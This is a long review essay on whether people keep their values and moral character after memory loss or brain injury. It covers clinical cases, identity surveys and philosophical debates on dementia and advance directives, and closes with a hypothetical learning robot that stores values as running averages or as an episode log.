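The two callous young adults with prefrontal injuries from early childhood may help show whether people can keep a value after losing the part of the brain that helped them acquire it. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old. Surgeons removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well.

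The young woman stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and endangered her own baby. The young man lied, stole, threatened people and sometimes attacked them. Neither showed guilt. When researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old typically would.

People who injure the same region as adults usually reason much better than this about moral problems described to them. The researchers who examined the two young adults had also studied more than 25 such people, and reported that these patients generally did not steal or attack anyone. Like EVR, who went bankrupt, they mostly harmed themselves.

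Adults therefore seem to keep some of what they learned before the injury. They still know the rules and can explain them, and most still refrain from serious wrongdoing. But they lose much of the compassion and guilt that went with the rules, as Koenigs's patients did. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex evidently helps people to feel and apply their values as well as to acquire them. A value can therefore survive the damage in the sense of a principle that someone can state, but often not in the sense that includes caring about the people the principle protects.

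*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that people injured later in life may compensate by drawing on experience they gained while the region was intact, but also that early damage may stop connected regions from developing normally. If it does, the two young adults may have behaved worse than people injured later because more of their brains worked badly, not only because they had missed the chance to learn. They are also only two cases, and doctors are more likely to hear about a child with frontal damage who goes on to steal than about one who grows up considerate.

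Their memories were normal. Half an hour after learning a list of words, the young woman recalled it better than almost anyone her age. She could presumably remember many of the times her parents had told her off for stealing, but she kept stealing.

### Whether memory and moral character come apart

One group of patients may do badly on a memory test and normally on a moral test only because the memory test is harder, so that any brain disease would lower scores on it first. Neurologists therefore look for a double dissociation, which here would also require a second group with good memory and impaired moral character.

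Mendez and colleagues' results come close on moral judgement, because the patients with Alzheimer's disease answered the footbridge story much like healthy people, while those with frontotemporal dementia did not. The memory results are less convincing. On a measure of how much of a word list patients retained, the frontotemporal group averaged only slightly higher (6.5) than the Alzheimer's group (5.7), and the two groups recognised the words about equally well. Mendez and colleagues gave no memory scores for the healthy people, so it is unclear whether the frontotemporal group's memory was normal.

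Patients with more limited damage do not provide a clean double dissociation either. Two of Koenigs's six patients had below-normal memory scores. According to McCormick and colleagues' review, people with ventromedial damage can describe a single remembered moment in as much detail as other people, but struggle to recount a whole event, such as what happened over an afternoon. McCormick and colleagues also found that people with hippocampal damage were unusually unwilling to kill one person to save several, so their moral judgments are not entirely normal.

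On a strict definition, then, a dissociation between memory and moral character is unproven. The two do dissociate in a looser sense, because the people with the worst memories are not the ones who most often steal or stop feeling guilty. This casts doubt on the idea that moral character declines in step with episodic memory, but it does not show that the two are independent.

A better test would follow both groups from soon after diagnosis, alongside healthy people of the same age, and measure their memory for both life events and lists of words. It would also need a measure of honesty that doesn't depend on memory, such as whether they correct a cashier who has just given them too much change.

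## Surveys on what makes someone the same person

Whether a patient corrects a cashier is evidence of his honesty, but psychologists have more often studied whether other people think he is still the same person. The best-known hypothesis, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols's "essential moral self", is that people treat moral traits as more important to someone's identity than memories or any other part of the mind.

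This claim is about observers' judgments, so whether it is true does not depend on how amnesia actually affects people's character.

### Jim's brain transplant

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, report five online surveys of Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant in 2049. After a car accident, doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with new tissue. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement that the transplant recipient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), so a higher score means a greater change of identity.

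| What Jim lost | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| All his desires | 3.7 |
| All memories from before the accident | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

A score of 4 meant "neutral". On average, people leaned towards agreeing that Jim was still Jim when he had lost his memories, and leaned only slightly towards disagreeing when he had lost his conscience.

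Participants were also told that, apart from the lost memories, Jim "thinks and acts the same way as before the accident". They therefore didn't have to judge whether amnesia would make him less honest, so their answers are no evidence about whether character survives memory loss.

At least one participant did not accept this part of the story, and asked how Jim could still be Jim if he remembered nothing he had learned while growing up. This person thought Jim "would have a different character/personality" and so would be someone else. The participant seems to have agreed that character matters to identity, but assumed that amnesia would change it. If others made the same assumption, the score of 3.7 overstates how much memory matters to people in its own right. Strohminger and Nichols had coders sort everyone's explanations. Among people who read about the lost conscience, 61 per cent said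 that morality itself makes someone who he is, but only 34 per cent of those who read about amnesia said this about memory.

The two losses may also differ in size. A man who can't tell right from wrong and is unmoved by others' suffering could hardly act as before in every other way. Participants may have imagined Jim's daily behaviour changing much more when he lost his conscience than when he lost his memories.

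### Which memories matter

In the second survey, which covered smaller changes, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently removed one trait without affecting the rest of the mind. Participants rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). The average rating was 60.7 per cent for moral traits, 51.8 for personality traits such as shyness, 40.4 for desires and preferences, 39.2 for memories and 37.7 for perception.

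The average for memories combines very different items:

| What the pill removed | Average change |
|---|---|
| Traumatic memories | 65.5% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
| Knowledge of maths | 44.5% |
| Knowing how to play the piano | 29.5% |
| Memories of commuting to work | 21.7% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20.4% |

Traumatic memories scored slightly higher than empathy for the suffering of others (64.3 per cent). With only the first two kinds of memory, the average would have been about 59 per cent, almost the same as for moral traits. The overall score for memory is therefore low partly because the list included cycling and commuting.

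Strohminger and Nichols think memories matter to people when they concern relationships. Their evidence is that losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for celebrities. But participants may also have rated traumatic memories highly because they saw them as memories of episodes that shape character. Someone who no longer remembers a violent father, for example, might become more trusting, or less protective of other children.

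The remaining surveys concerned a soul that moves into a new body, a person reborn after death, and an old friend whom the participant has not seen for 40 years. In the last, which is the most realistic, 79 participants rated how much various changes would alter the friend's "true self". Moral changes averaged 62.3 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for changes in memory. Every moral change, even becoming more humble, scored higher than every non-moral change.

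In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, Feldman and Wong (2025) report that they successfully replicated the 2014 work and added comparisons of morality with ideology and religion.

### Families of people with dementia

People may judge imaginary pills and transplants differently from a real illness in someone they love. Strohminger and Nichols therefore surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients for *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly weakens the muscles and served as a comparison. About three-quarters of the participants were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

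| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

Families saw the most change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in ALS, although all three illnesses disrupted daily life about equally. The two dementias differed much less from each other in identity change than either did from ALS.

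Participants also rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and generosity, and 15 traits with little to do with morality, such as humour and curiosity. They also rated symptoms such as memory loss. Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each kind of change predicted perceived identity change when the others stayed the same.

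Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73. Suppose two women have husbands with equally bad memory, speech and depression, but one reports one standard deviation more moral change. That is roughly the difference between an average patient and one who has changed more than five out of six patients. The model predicts that she will rate her husband's identity change 0.73 of a standard deviation higher, a large difference. The coefficient for amnesia was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Change in the non-moral traits made no difference either. Language problems had a small effect (0.15).

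The result for memory is less clear in Alzheimer's disease alone, where Strohminger and Nichols asked in detail about several kinds of memory loss. Moral change was still the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.52 (the text of the paper gives 0.56). The coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, about half as large. If memory loss had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about one time in ten, so the result is not statistically reliable. Memory loss could still have a moderate effect that a study of 114 families was too small to confirm.

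The most useful figure for judging whether character survives memory loss would be the amount of moral change that families reported in each disease. Strohminger and Nichols put this comparison in a supplementary chart, and they concentrate in the main text on how moral change relates to identity. The Alzheimer's result still implies that some relatives saw more moral change than others in patients with the same diagnosis. If every family had reported the same amount, moral change could not have predicted anything within that group.

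### How far to trust the families' answers

Strohminger and Nichols recruited participants through online support groups. People often join such groups because they are struggling, and a woman whose husband has become forgetful but is still gentle may have less reason to join than one whose husband now insults her. The sample may therefore exaggerate how often patients change morally. This bias is less likely to have created the link between moral change and identity, although it could have made the link look stronger or weaker. The participants were 85 per cent female, and most lived in English-speaking countries.

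A bigger problem is that the same person rated both the patient's moral traits and whether he still seemed like himself. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may rate her husband as less loyal and less grateful than his brother would. This alone would make the two ratings correlate. Her rating of his memory is probably less affected, because repeating the same question five times is a fairly obvious sign of memory loss. A study in which one relative rated the patient's conduct and another rated his identity would help separate the two judgments.

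Like K.C.'s mother, the informants had to describe from memory what the person had been like before symptoms appeared, on average eight years after they first noticed them. A wife whose marriage has since gone badly could remember the earlier years differently.

The survey found that moral change went with a worse relationship, and that perceived identity change accounted statistically for almost all of this link. Strohminger and Nichols infer that a moral change makes the patient seem like a different person, which then damages the relationship. They also tested the reverse order, in which a worse relationship makes the patient seem different, and found weaker links. But each person answered only once, so the survey can't establish which change came first.

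It is also unclear which changes count as moral. In a separate analysis of frontotemporal dementia, Strohminger and Nichols counted apathy as a moral symptom, along with antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy and loss of inhibition. But in their 2014 story about Jim, they treated losing all desire as different from losing one's conscience. As in Alzheimer's disease, a patient who has become apathetic may still hold the same values.

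### The same person or a similar one

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raised a more basic objection in *Nothing Personal* (2018). They argued that many of these experiments fail to distinguish identity from similarity. Identical twins are two people, even if they are alike in almost every way. A man who loses his conscience after an accident may be very unlike his former self, but he still owes the money he borrowed before it. On this view, someone who says that Jim is no longer Jim means only that Jim has changed a great deal.

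In English, "the same person" can mean either the very same individual or someone of the same kind, so the two are easy to confuse. Lithuanian has separate phrases, *tas pats* for the first and *toks pats* for the second. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, describe a study in which Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika used this distinction to clarify the question. Lithuanian participants were then more willing to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person.

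De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that similarity can't explain an important pattern in people's answers. Suppose that Bob starts out kind and becomes a man who robs shops and kicks dogs, or that he starts out that way and becomes kind. The change is equally large in both cases, but people tend to say that the improved Bob is still the same person and that the corrupted Bob is not. De Freitas and colleagues think this is because people believe everyone has a morally good "true self", which emerges when someone improves and disappears when they get worse.

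The 2014 pill survey does not fit this pattern neatly. Among moral traits, the two highest scores were for pills that removed psychopathy (73.6 per cent) and paedophilia (70.4 per cent), both improvements. Removing empathy scored lower. Psychopathy may be a more extreme trait than ordinary empathy, which would make the comparison unfair. Bob's two stories avoid this problem by reversing a single change.

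Replying to the letter from De Freitas and colleagues, Starmans and Bloom accepted that people see decline as a greater change than improvement, but denied that this has anything to do with whether the person still exists. Kindness may be the most important thing about Bob, they argued, but he could lose it and still exist. They pointed out that nobody takes "I'm just not myself today" literally. They also asked readers to think of anyone they knew, in life or in fiction, who had started out good and become immoral, and to consider whether that person had disappeared.

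One experiment supports Starmans and Bloom on this point. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues gave participants a fictional version of Phineas Gage's accident. Half read that Phineas changed from kind to cruel, and half read that he changed from cruel to kind. Participants then rated whether they agreed more with Art, who thinks that one person has changed, or with Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists, on a scale from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart). The average was 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. De Freitas and colleagues would expect this difference, but both averages are on Art's side of the scale.

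The researchers also asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. Here the direction of the change made no difference. Some 92.0 per cent of participants answered "one" when Phineas became cruel, and 93.1 per cent did when he became kind. Both groups also strongly agreed that the man after the accident was the one who originally had the opposite character.

When researchers describe a man whose entire brain has been replaced with another person's, most people say he is now a different person, though a substantial minority disagree. The answers about Phineas therefore probably do not come from a general reluctance to say that the same body can be two different people at different times.

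Some researchers still doubt that "similarity" is an adequate explanation. Urminsky and Bartels point out that the number of features two things share does not fully explain even simple judgments of similarity, and does not always best predict whether people think someone is still the same person. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* grants that nobody would stop the changed Phineas from withdrawing money from Phineas's bank account, and treats it as a puzzle that people still feel he isn't Phineas. Dual character concepts are ones people can apply in two ways. For example, a physicist who invents data is a scientist by profession, but many people would say he isn't a true scientist. They may similarly think that the man at the bank is Phineas but is no longer truly Phineas.

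### Duties to someone who has changed

Everett and colleagues tried to answer the objection by asking what people would do. We owe special duties to particular people, such as our mothers, and these duties do not normally lapse when the person changes jobs or hair colour. People who think a loved one has only become less similar to her former self should therefore feel the same duties towards her as before, while those who think she is gone should feel fewer.

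Participants chose someone close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. In one version neither patient's mind changed, in another both lost all their memories, and in a third both lost their moral conscience. In the first experiment, with 290 people, both patients then fell ill and there was enough medicine for only one. In the second, with 288 people, participants could take one patient home and become their full-time carer.

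| Answer | No mental change | Lost memories | Lost conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: neither patient is my loved one | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| First experiment: save neither | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Second experiment: neither patient is my loved one | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Second experiment: care for neither | 16% | 28% | 32% |

In the first experiment, participants were more willing to let both patients die when the patients had lost their conscience than when they had lost their memories. This looks like good evidence for Everett and colleagues' view. But even when the patients had lost their conscience, 67 per cent of participants chose to save the one with their loved one's brain.

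The second experiment, which was preregistered, did not replicate the central finding. Participants rated identity about the same in all three versions, and felt no less duty towards a loved one without a conscience than towards one without memories. Everett and colleagues call this surprising and say they can't explain it.

The second experiment also casts doubt on using duties to measure identity. Participants felt less duty to care for a loved one who had lost either memories or conscience than for one whose mind was unchanged, yet their ratings of identity did not differ reliably. Something other than identity must have reduced their sense of duty. Perhaps they thought that a patient who didn't know them would gain less from their care, or feared living with someone who had no conscience. A mother may refuse to live with her violent son without doubting that he is her son.

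Everett and colleagues also argue that identity and similarity may not be completely separate. They suggest statutes of limitations, which prevent prosecution for some crimes after a certain number of years, partly reflect a sense that the offender has changed too much to answer for what he did. But the offender usually keeps his name, debts and marriage after the time limit passes, and such laws have other purposes, such as protecting defendants when the evidence has become unreliable.

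The surveys are good evidence that people see losing one's conscience as a more profound change than losing one's memories, but weak evidence that they think someone who becomes cruel has literally ceased to exist.

### Children, other cultures and the observer's own values

People seem to judge changes to their own identity much as they judge changes to someone else's. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, asked 103 American adults how much they and a stranger called Chris would each change if a pill altered one of their beliefs, memories or preferences. For widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong, the answers averaged 41 per cent for oneself and 43 per cent for Chris. For memories, they averaged about 36 per cent for both, but the difference between these beliefs and memories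 was not statistically reliable. Controversial moral beliefs, such as those about abortion, scored no higher than memories.

This result is weaker for morality than the 2014 one, but the studies asked different questions. Participants here imagined a change to one memory, such as their saddest, while Jim in the earlier story lost all memory of his past. Healthy people may also guess wrongly about themselves, since H.M. still felt that he was the same person despite his amnesia.

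Children share part of the adult view. Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) found that 8- to 10-year-olds, like adults, thought that someone would change more if a widely shared moral belief changed than if a controversial one did. Adults, but not children, also thought that a person would change more by coming to believe that hitting was acceptable than by giving up that belief. Science Trends' *Do Moral Beliefs Shape Personalities in Adults and Adolescents* suggests that children may have a weaker belief in a good true self, but notes that the researchers tested fewer children than adults and that the task may not have been sensitive enough.

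Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found a similar belief in a good true self in three cultures that value relationships more than individual independence. In *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, Strohminger (2018) points to the *atman* of Hinduism and Jainism, a true self that passes from one life to the next and is closely associated with moral wisdom. This religious doctrine shows that the idea is widespread, but it does not measure how ordinary believers would judge a neighbour with amnesia.

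Judgments about the true self also depend on what the observer thinks is good. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two 2014 experiments with a new sample of 803 Americans. Participants again thought moral improvements reflected a person's true self more than moral declines did, but the difference was about half its original size on one measure and two-thirds on another. Liberals were more likely to see the true self in changes towards liberal values, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones. This effect was much larger than in the original experiment.

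If a man with dementia gives up his lifelong conservative views, these results suggest that his liberal daughter is more likely than his conservative son to think his real self has emerged. The siblings could agree about how his values have changed and still disagree about whether he is more himself than before.

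## Philosophical arguments about valuing without a remembered past

The siblings who disagree about their father are taking sides in an old philosophical argument about what makes someone the same person over time. Since the 1980s, philosophers and lawyers have also argued about whether a man in his condition still has values, and whether his carers should follow any he has now or the ones he held before.

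### From Locke to quasi-memory

John Locke set out his theory of personal identity in 1694, in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He distinguished a human being, a living body of a certain kind, from a person, a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. On his theory, a woman is the same person as whoever stole an apple years ago if she can be conscious of the theft as her own act. Most readers take this to mean that she can remember doing it. Locke accepted that someone who lost all memory of part of his life, with no chance of recovering it, would be the same man who had lived through those years but not the same person.

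Joseph Butler, an English bishop, objected in 1736 that explaining personal identity by memory is circular. A man may vividly believe that he led a cavalry charge, but he remembers leading it only if he was the one who led it. We must therefore know whether he is the same person as the cavalryman before we can know whether he really remembers, so memory can't be what makes him the same person.

In 1970 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker offered a way to avoid the circularity Joseph Butler had seen in defining personal identity in terms of memory. He defined quasi-memory without mentioning identity, so a theory can use it to define identity without being circular. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody really had it, and that experience caused the apparent memory in the right way. Derek Parfit later illustrated the idea with a story in which surgeons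 copy Paul's memories of Venice into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Venice, so she can't remember it, but she quasi-remembers it.

Quasi-memory does not connect K.C. to his earlier self, because he had no memories of events. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, raised the problem of ordinary forgetting by imagining an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. Locke's defenders answer that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to connect the general to the boy, but this does not help K.C. either, because he had no such chain.

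Against the episodic necessity hypothesis, Carl Craver argues that lasting character also supplies causal links. If what matters is that earlier states of mind cause later ones in the right way, there is no obvious reason to count only memories. A woman may be patient this year because she was patient last year, even if she can't remember any occasion when she was patient. Parfit's own theory allows for this. Gligorov and Langston explain in *Do You Remember Who You Are?* (2021) that he counted lasting beliefs, desires, ideals and character as psychological connections, along with the link between an intention and the act that carries it out.

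On a theory of this kind, a person can survive the loss of every episodic memory. But the argument assumes that character lasts, so it is not evidence that anyone's values survive amnesia. Only observation can show whether K.C.'s character lasted. A person's values can also change even if the person survives. Gligorov and Langston argue that continuity requires only enough similarity between one stage of life and the next, so a woman of 95 may have little in common with herself at 25. A generous girl could become a mean old woman by small steps, without a break in continuity.

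### Margo and the living will

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel, apparently in random order. He thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her case to pose a problem in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) describes a version in which Margo, while still competent, signed a document stating what should happen to her if she developed Alzheimer's. If she used it to refuse life-saving treatment and now gets pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

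Dworkin thought they should. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes their life as a whole a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates the difference with two examples. Giving a woman dolls because she enjoyed them as a child is pointless if she would no longer enjoy them. But it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beautiful wooden boat for his sake, because he cared about the boat itself and not just the pleasure of owning it. Dworkin thought Margo's wish to avoid a life with dementia was like the sailor's wish. In his view, it is still her interest even though she no longer understands it, and it outweighs her pleasure in painting.

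In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) defends following a person's earlier wishes on grounds of autonomy. He argues that we let people make bad decisions because autonomy lets them shape their lives according to their own values. That people usually know what is best for them can't be the only reason, because we also let them do what they themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking when they would prefer to give up. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to shape her life by her values, so Dworkin concludes that her carers should follow the last decision she made while she had it.

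Dworkin tests this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is competent, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that made him need blood has also temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy even though he is asking for it. He draws the same conclusion about a patient with dementia who pleads for treatment that she once refused. He admits that we may be unable to deny her the treatment, but says that giving it would go against her autonomy.

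Unlike Margo, the Witness will regain his senses and have to live with what the doctors did, which weakens the comparison. Dworkin replies that future regret can't be the reason for refusing him blood, since we would give blood to a competent man who begged for it even if we knew he would regret it tomorrow. This shows that regret is not enough to override a competent man's plea. But regret could still matter when the man pleading is deranged, and then we could learn little about Margo from the Witness's case.

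The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks Dworkin gives earlier wishes too much weight. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that healthy people tend to overestimate how miserable illness and disability will make them, so they may refuse treatment because of this mistake. Patients often adapt, and many have forgotten the values behind their instructions and now care about other things.

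The point about mistaken predictions applies to only some of these documents. A woman who refused treatment because she expected to be miserable was mistaken if she turns out to be happy. But another may have foreseen that she would be happy and refused anyway, because she did not want her life to end that way. To argue for treating her, Dresser has to rely on the claim that doctors owe more to the patient in front of them than to the wishes she has forgotten.

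Dresser also suggested in 1986 that the patient might not be the same person who signed the directive. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not. If Craver is right that character can connect a person to her past, forgetting alone would not make Margo someone else, though a severe change of character might, at least on a theory like Parfit's.

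### Patients who can still value things

Dworkin assumed that people as ill as Margo can no longer form critical interests. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) accepts most of his framework but disputes this. In her encyclopedia entry, which also describes the sailor's boat, she divides Dworkin's idea of autonomy into two abilities: holding convictions about what is good, which she calls valuing, and acting on those convictions in complicated circumstances. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still believe that helping others is good, but be too confused to work out how to help anyone. Dworkin would say that she has lost her autonomy. Jaworska thinks that the woman's present values should guide her treatment, and that her carers should supply the practical ability she lacks.

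Later writers illustrate this with Martha, a 75-year-old with Alzheimer's who can't name the month and is starting to lose her way around her day centre. She regularly takes part in research on the disease. She says she could refuse, but will do it if it helps herself and others. She seems satisfied afterwards, and gets angry if staff turn her away. Her stated reason and lasting concern to take part suggest that she values helping people, although someone who merely enjoyed the outing could be just as angry.

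Dworkin thought critical interests require a grasp of one's life as a whole, and *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* quotes his view that people with advanced dementia have no sense of "a whole life, a past joined to a future". But Martha's conviction is about helping people rather than the shape of her life, so she can hold it without knowing what she did last week. Dworkin also thought the loss in advanced dementia goes deeper than an amnesiac's ignorance of his past. K.C. could still weigh a sum of money now against a larger one later, so he might have had critical interests even on Dworkin's view.

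*The Ability to Value* (2024) divides this ability more finely than Jaworska does, into four components: having values, accessing them, reasoning with them and acting on the result. A person with a poor memory could fail at any of the last three and still have the value. One example from this debate is a man with dementia who badly wants a new truck and doesn't realise that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security. If he gives up the idea as soon as his daughter points this out, he still cares about the children and had failed to make the connection. If he understands her but is unconcerned, he may have stopped caring about them.

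Jaworska accepts that some values may not survive. In her encyclopedia entry, a woman who once prized independence above everything loses that commitment but still values her ties to her family. *Remaining True to Ourselves* defends a "Revision Model", on which becoming unable to understand a value is different from changing one's mind about it. The woman never decided that independence was unimportant, so it may still count when others judge what is good for her. This gives her family a reason to respect her old value, but it is not evidence that she still has it. If independence no longer affects what she says, feels or does, it is no longer part of her moral character.

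### Ruth's debt

Kindness is a general disposition, so a woman with no memory of yesterday can comfort a crying stranger, because everything she needs to know is in front of her. But she can't deliberately keep a promise unless she knows about it, because a promise is a commitment made to one person on one occasion.

Suppose that Ruth, an honest woman who can't form new memories, borrows £40 from Tom on Monday and promises to repay him on Thursday. On Thursday she has the money but doesn't know she owes it, so she doesn't pay. She has broken her promise, but she hasn't been dishonest, because she didn't knowingly keep money she owed him.

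Suppose Tom reminds Ruth of the loan. She could truthfully say that she doesn't remember it, and someone less honest with the same amnesia might say no more. Ruth checks her diary, finds "Owe Tom £40" in her own handwriting, apologises and pays. She still can't recall borrowing the money, but knowing that she borrowed it is enough, and a diary can supply that knowledge as well as memory can.

Ruth's honesty also matters on Monday. If she knows she forgets things, she shouldn't make a promise without writing it down. Even then, she may not look at the note in time. ML, the patient who kept lending money, carried a written reminder not to. Ruth also depends on Tom's honesty, because he could ask for the £40 again next week if she didn't record the payment.

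Ruth's debt to Tom is difficult for Locke to explain. He used "person" as a legal and moral term, for deciding who should answer for an action, and on his theory people are not accountable for what they can't be conscious of having done. He said courts still punish a man for what he did while drunk and no longer remembers because they can't tell real forgetting from pretence. That doesn't explain Ruth's debt, because Tom knows her forgetting is real and she still owes him the money.

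Remorse depends on memory in a different way. Suppose Ruth shouted at Tom when he first mentioned the loan, but has forgotten doing so. When he tells her, she can be sorry, just as a man can be horrified to learn what he did during a drunken blackout. But people often feel remorse for what they meant as well as what they did. Ruth can't recall whether she was frightened or wanted to hurt him, so she can only guess what she should be sorry for. By the next day she will also have forgotten apologizing. One apology may be enough for Tom, but Ruth will not be more careful next time unless some of her unease remains.

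### Whether a value needs a life story

Narrative theories tie character more closely to the past. Gligorov and Langston describe the philosopher Marya Schechtman's view that traits and actions belong to a person through the coherent story she can tell about her life. This suggests that a disposition must have a place in that story to count as a value rather than a habit. Suppose Ruth is honest because her father's frauds ruined the family and she resolved to be different. If she forgets all of that, she may be left with only a reflex to tell the truth.

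This is partly right. We would hesitate to call a man honest if he told the truth only because lying made him feel sick and he could see nothing else wrong with it. But a person's reason for holding a value need not come from her own past. Ruth may think that people who have been lied to can't make sensible decisions, which she can know without remembering her father. She could even know about her father's frauds as a fact, as K.C. knew many facts about himself. Gligorov and Langston reject narrative theories partly because such theories might exclude people with limited language. They think a person can have a concept of herself by treating certain traits and values as central.

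Love is a harder case, because the reasons for loving someone usually come from a shared past. The philosopher Niko Kolodny imagines a biographer who marries the woman he wrote about, then loses all memory of their relationship. He still remembers the admirable character he described in his book, but Kolodny doubts that he could still love her. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, in *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, extend the story. Suppose the biographer reads in his diaries that he has been happily married to her for ten years. He now has the reason that Kolodny thinks was missing, yet we still would not expect him to love her. They argue that he lacks the emotional effect of those ten years, which can remain even in someone who has lost the memories and no longer knows the facts.

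Their main example is Doris Hoffman, whose daughter Debbie filmed her for the documentary *Complaints of a Dutiful Daughter*. Doris has Alzheimer's disease. She no longer knows that Debbie is her daughter and wonders whether they were at school together, but she still wants Debbie to be happy, to stay with her and to love her back. Trying to describe her feelings for Debbie and Debbie's partner, she says, "there's something close that's still with me and I'm grateful for it."

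Franklin-Hall and Jaworska argue that this is more than a warm feeling. On their account, caring about something means being disposed over a long period to worry when it is in trouble, feel relief when the trouble passes, grieve if it is lost, and consider its good when deciding what to do. None of that requires a belief about why the thing deserves such concern. Doris still looks for reasons, and her guesses about school suggest that she assumes her feelings have an explanation, although she can't find it.

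This is the best reply to the narrative view because it doesn't depend on replacing lost memories with general principles. H.M.'s case provides some support from outside the film. When he was about forty, his mother went into hospital for minor surgery. He quickly forgot where she was but seemed to feel for days that something was wrong. However, a lingering worry is much less than love, and Doris's words are vague enough to allow other interpretations.

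Doris's case also shows that an attachment to a particular person can survive without memory of how it formed. She may know from her closeness to Debbie that Debbie matters, but she can't learn from it about a particular obligation, such as a promise to ring Debbie on Friday.

Feelings with no remembered reason can also attach to the wrong person. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska consider the objection that a dose of the hormone oxytocin might make Doris feel close to complete strangers and so assume that they matter to her. They reply that her feelings for Debbie are more specific than that because they come from a long history, and that other people's reactions help correct her mistakes. Debbie returns her affection, while a stranger would probably be more reserved. This correction works only if the people around her are honest, since a stranger who wanted her money might also act affectionately.

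## Where an artificial learner's values would be stored

Doris Hoffman still loved Debbie after forgetting that Debbie was her daughter, so something other than recollection must have sustained the attachment. Nobody can point to where her brain stores that attachment, but an engineer who builds an artificial learner decides where it stores what it learns. That decision affects what the learner loses when someone clears its context, restores an earlier copy or erases an experience.

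A household robot that learned as a brain does would keep learning for as long as it ran. Nobody has built one, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that developers have to retrain current language models to update them. In this hypothetical example, a family raises such a robot, which starts with a few built-in drives. One day it finds a toy behind the sofa and returns it to the child who lost it. The child is delighted, and one of the drives turns that delight into a reward, a number that makes the robot more likely to do the same again. After many similar rewards, it reliably returns whatever it finds.

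### A running value or a log of episodes

Engineers could build this disposition in two ways. The robot could keep a single number for the value of returning lost things and adjust it after every attempt. When it next finds a toy, it uses the number without needing a record of which children or toys produced it. Alternatively, the robot could keep only a log of separate episodes. When it finds a toy, it searches the log for similar occasions, averages how they turned out, and acts on the result.

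People seem to make decisions both by averaging past experiences and by recalling particular ones. In *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus*, Iyer (2025) explains that values averaged over many experiences can guide choices between familiar options. Averaging is not enough when someone has had only one or two relevant experiences, a point Iyer credits to Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who argued in 2017 that such decisions need episodic memory. For example, someone who has eaten in the same canteen a hundred times has a settled opinion of it, but someone choosing a wedding caterer may have to think back to the one wedding where the food was good.

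Lengyel and Dayan argued in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007) that choosing from remembered episodes is most useful very early in learning, before habits form. A young robot might therefore depend heavily on its log, and an older one on its running values.

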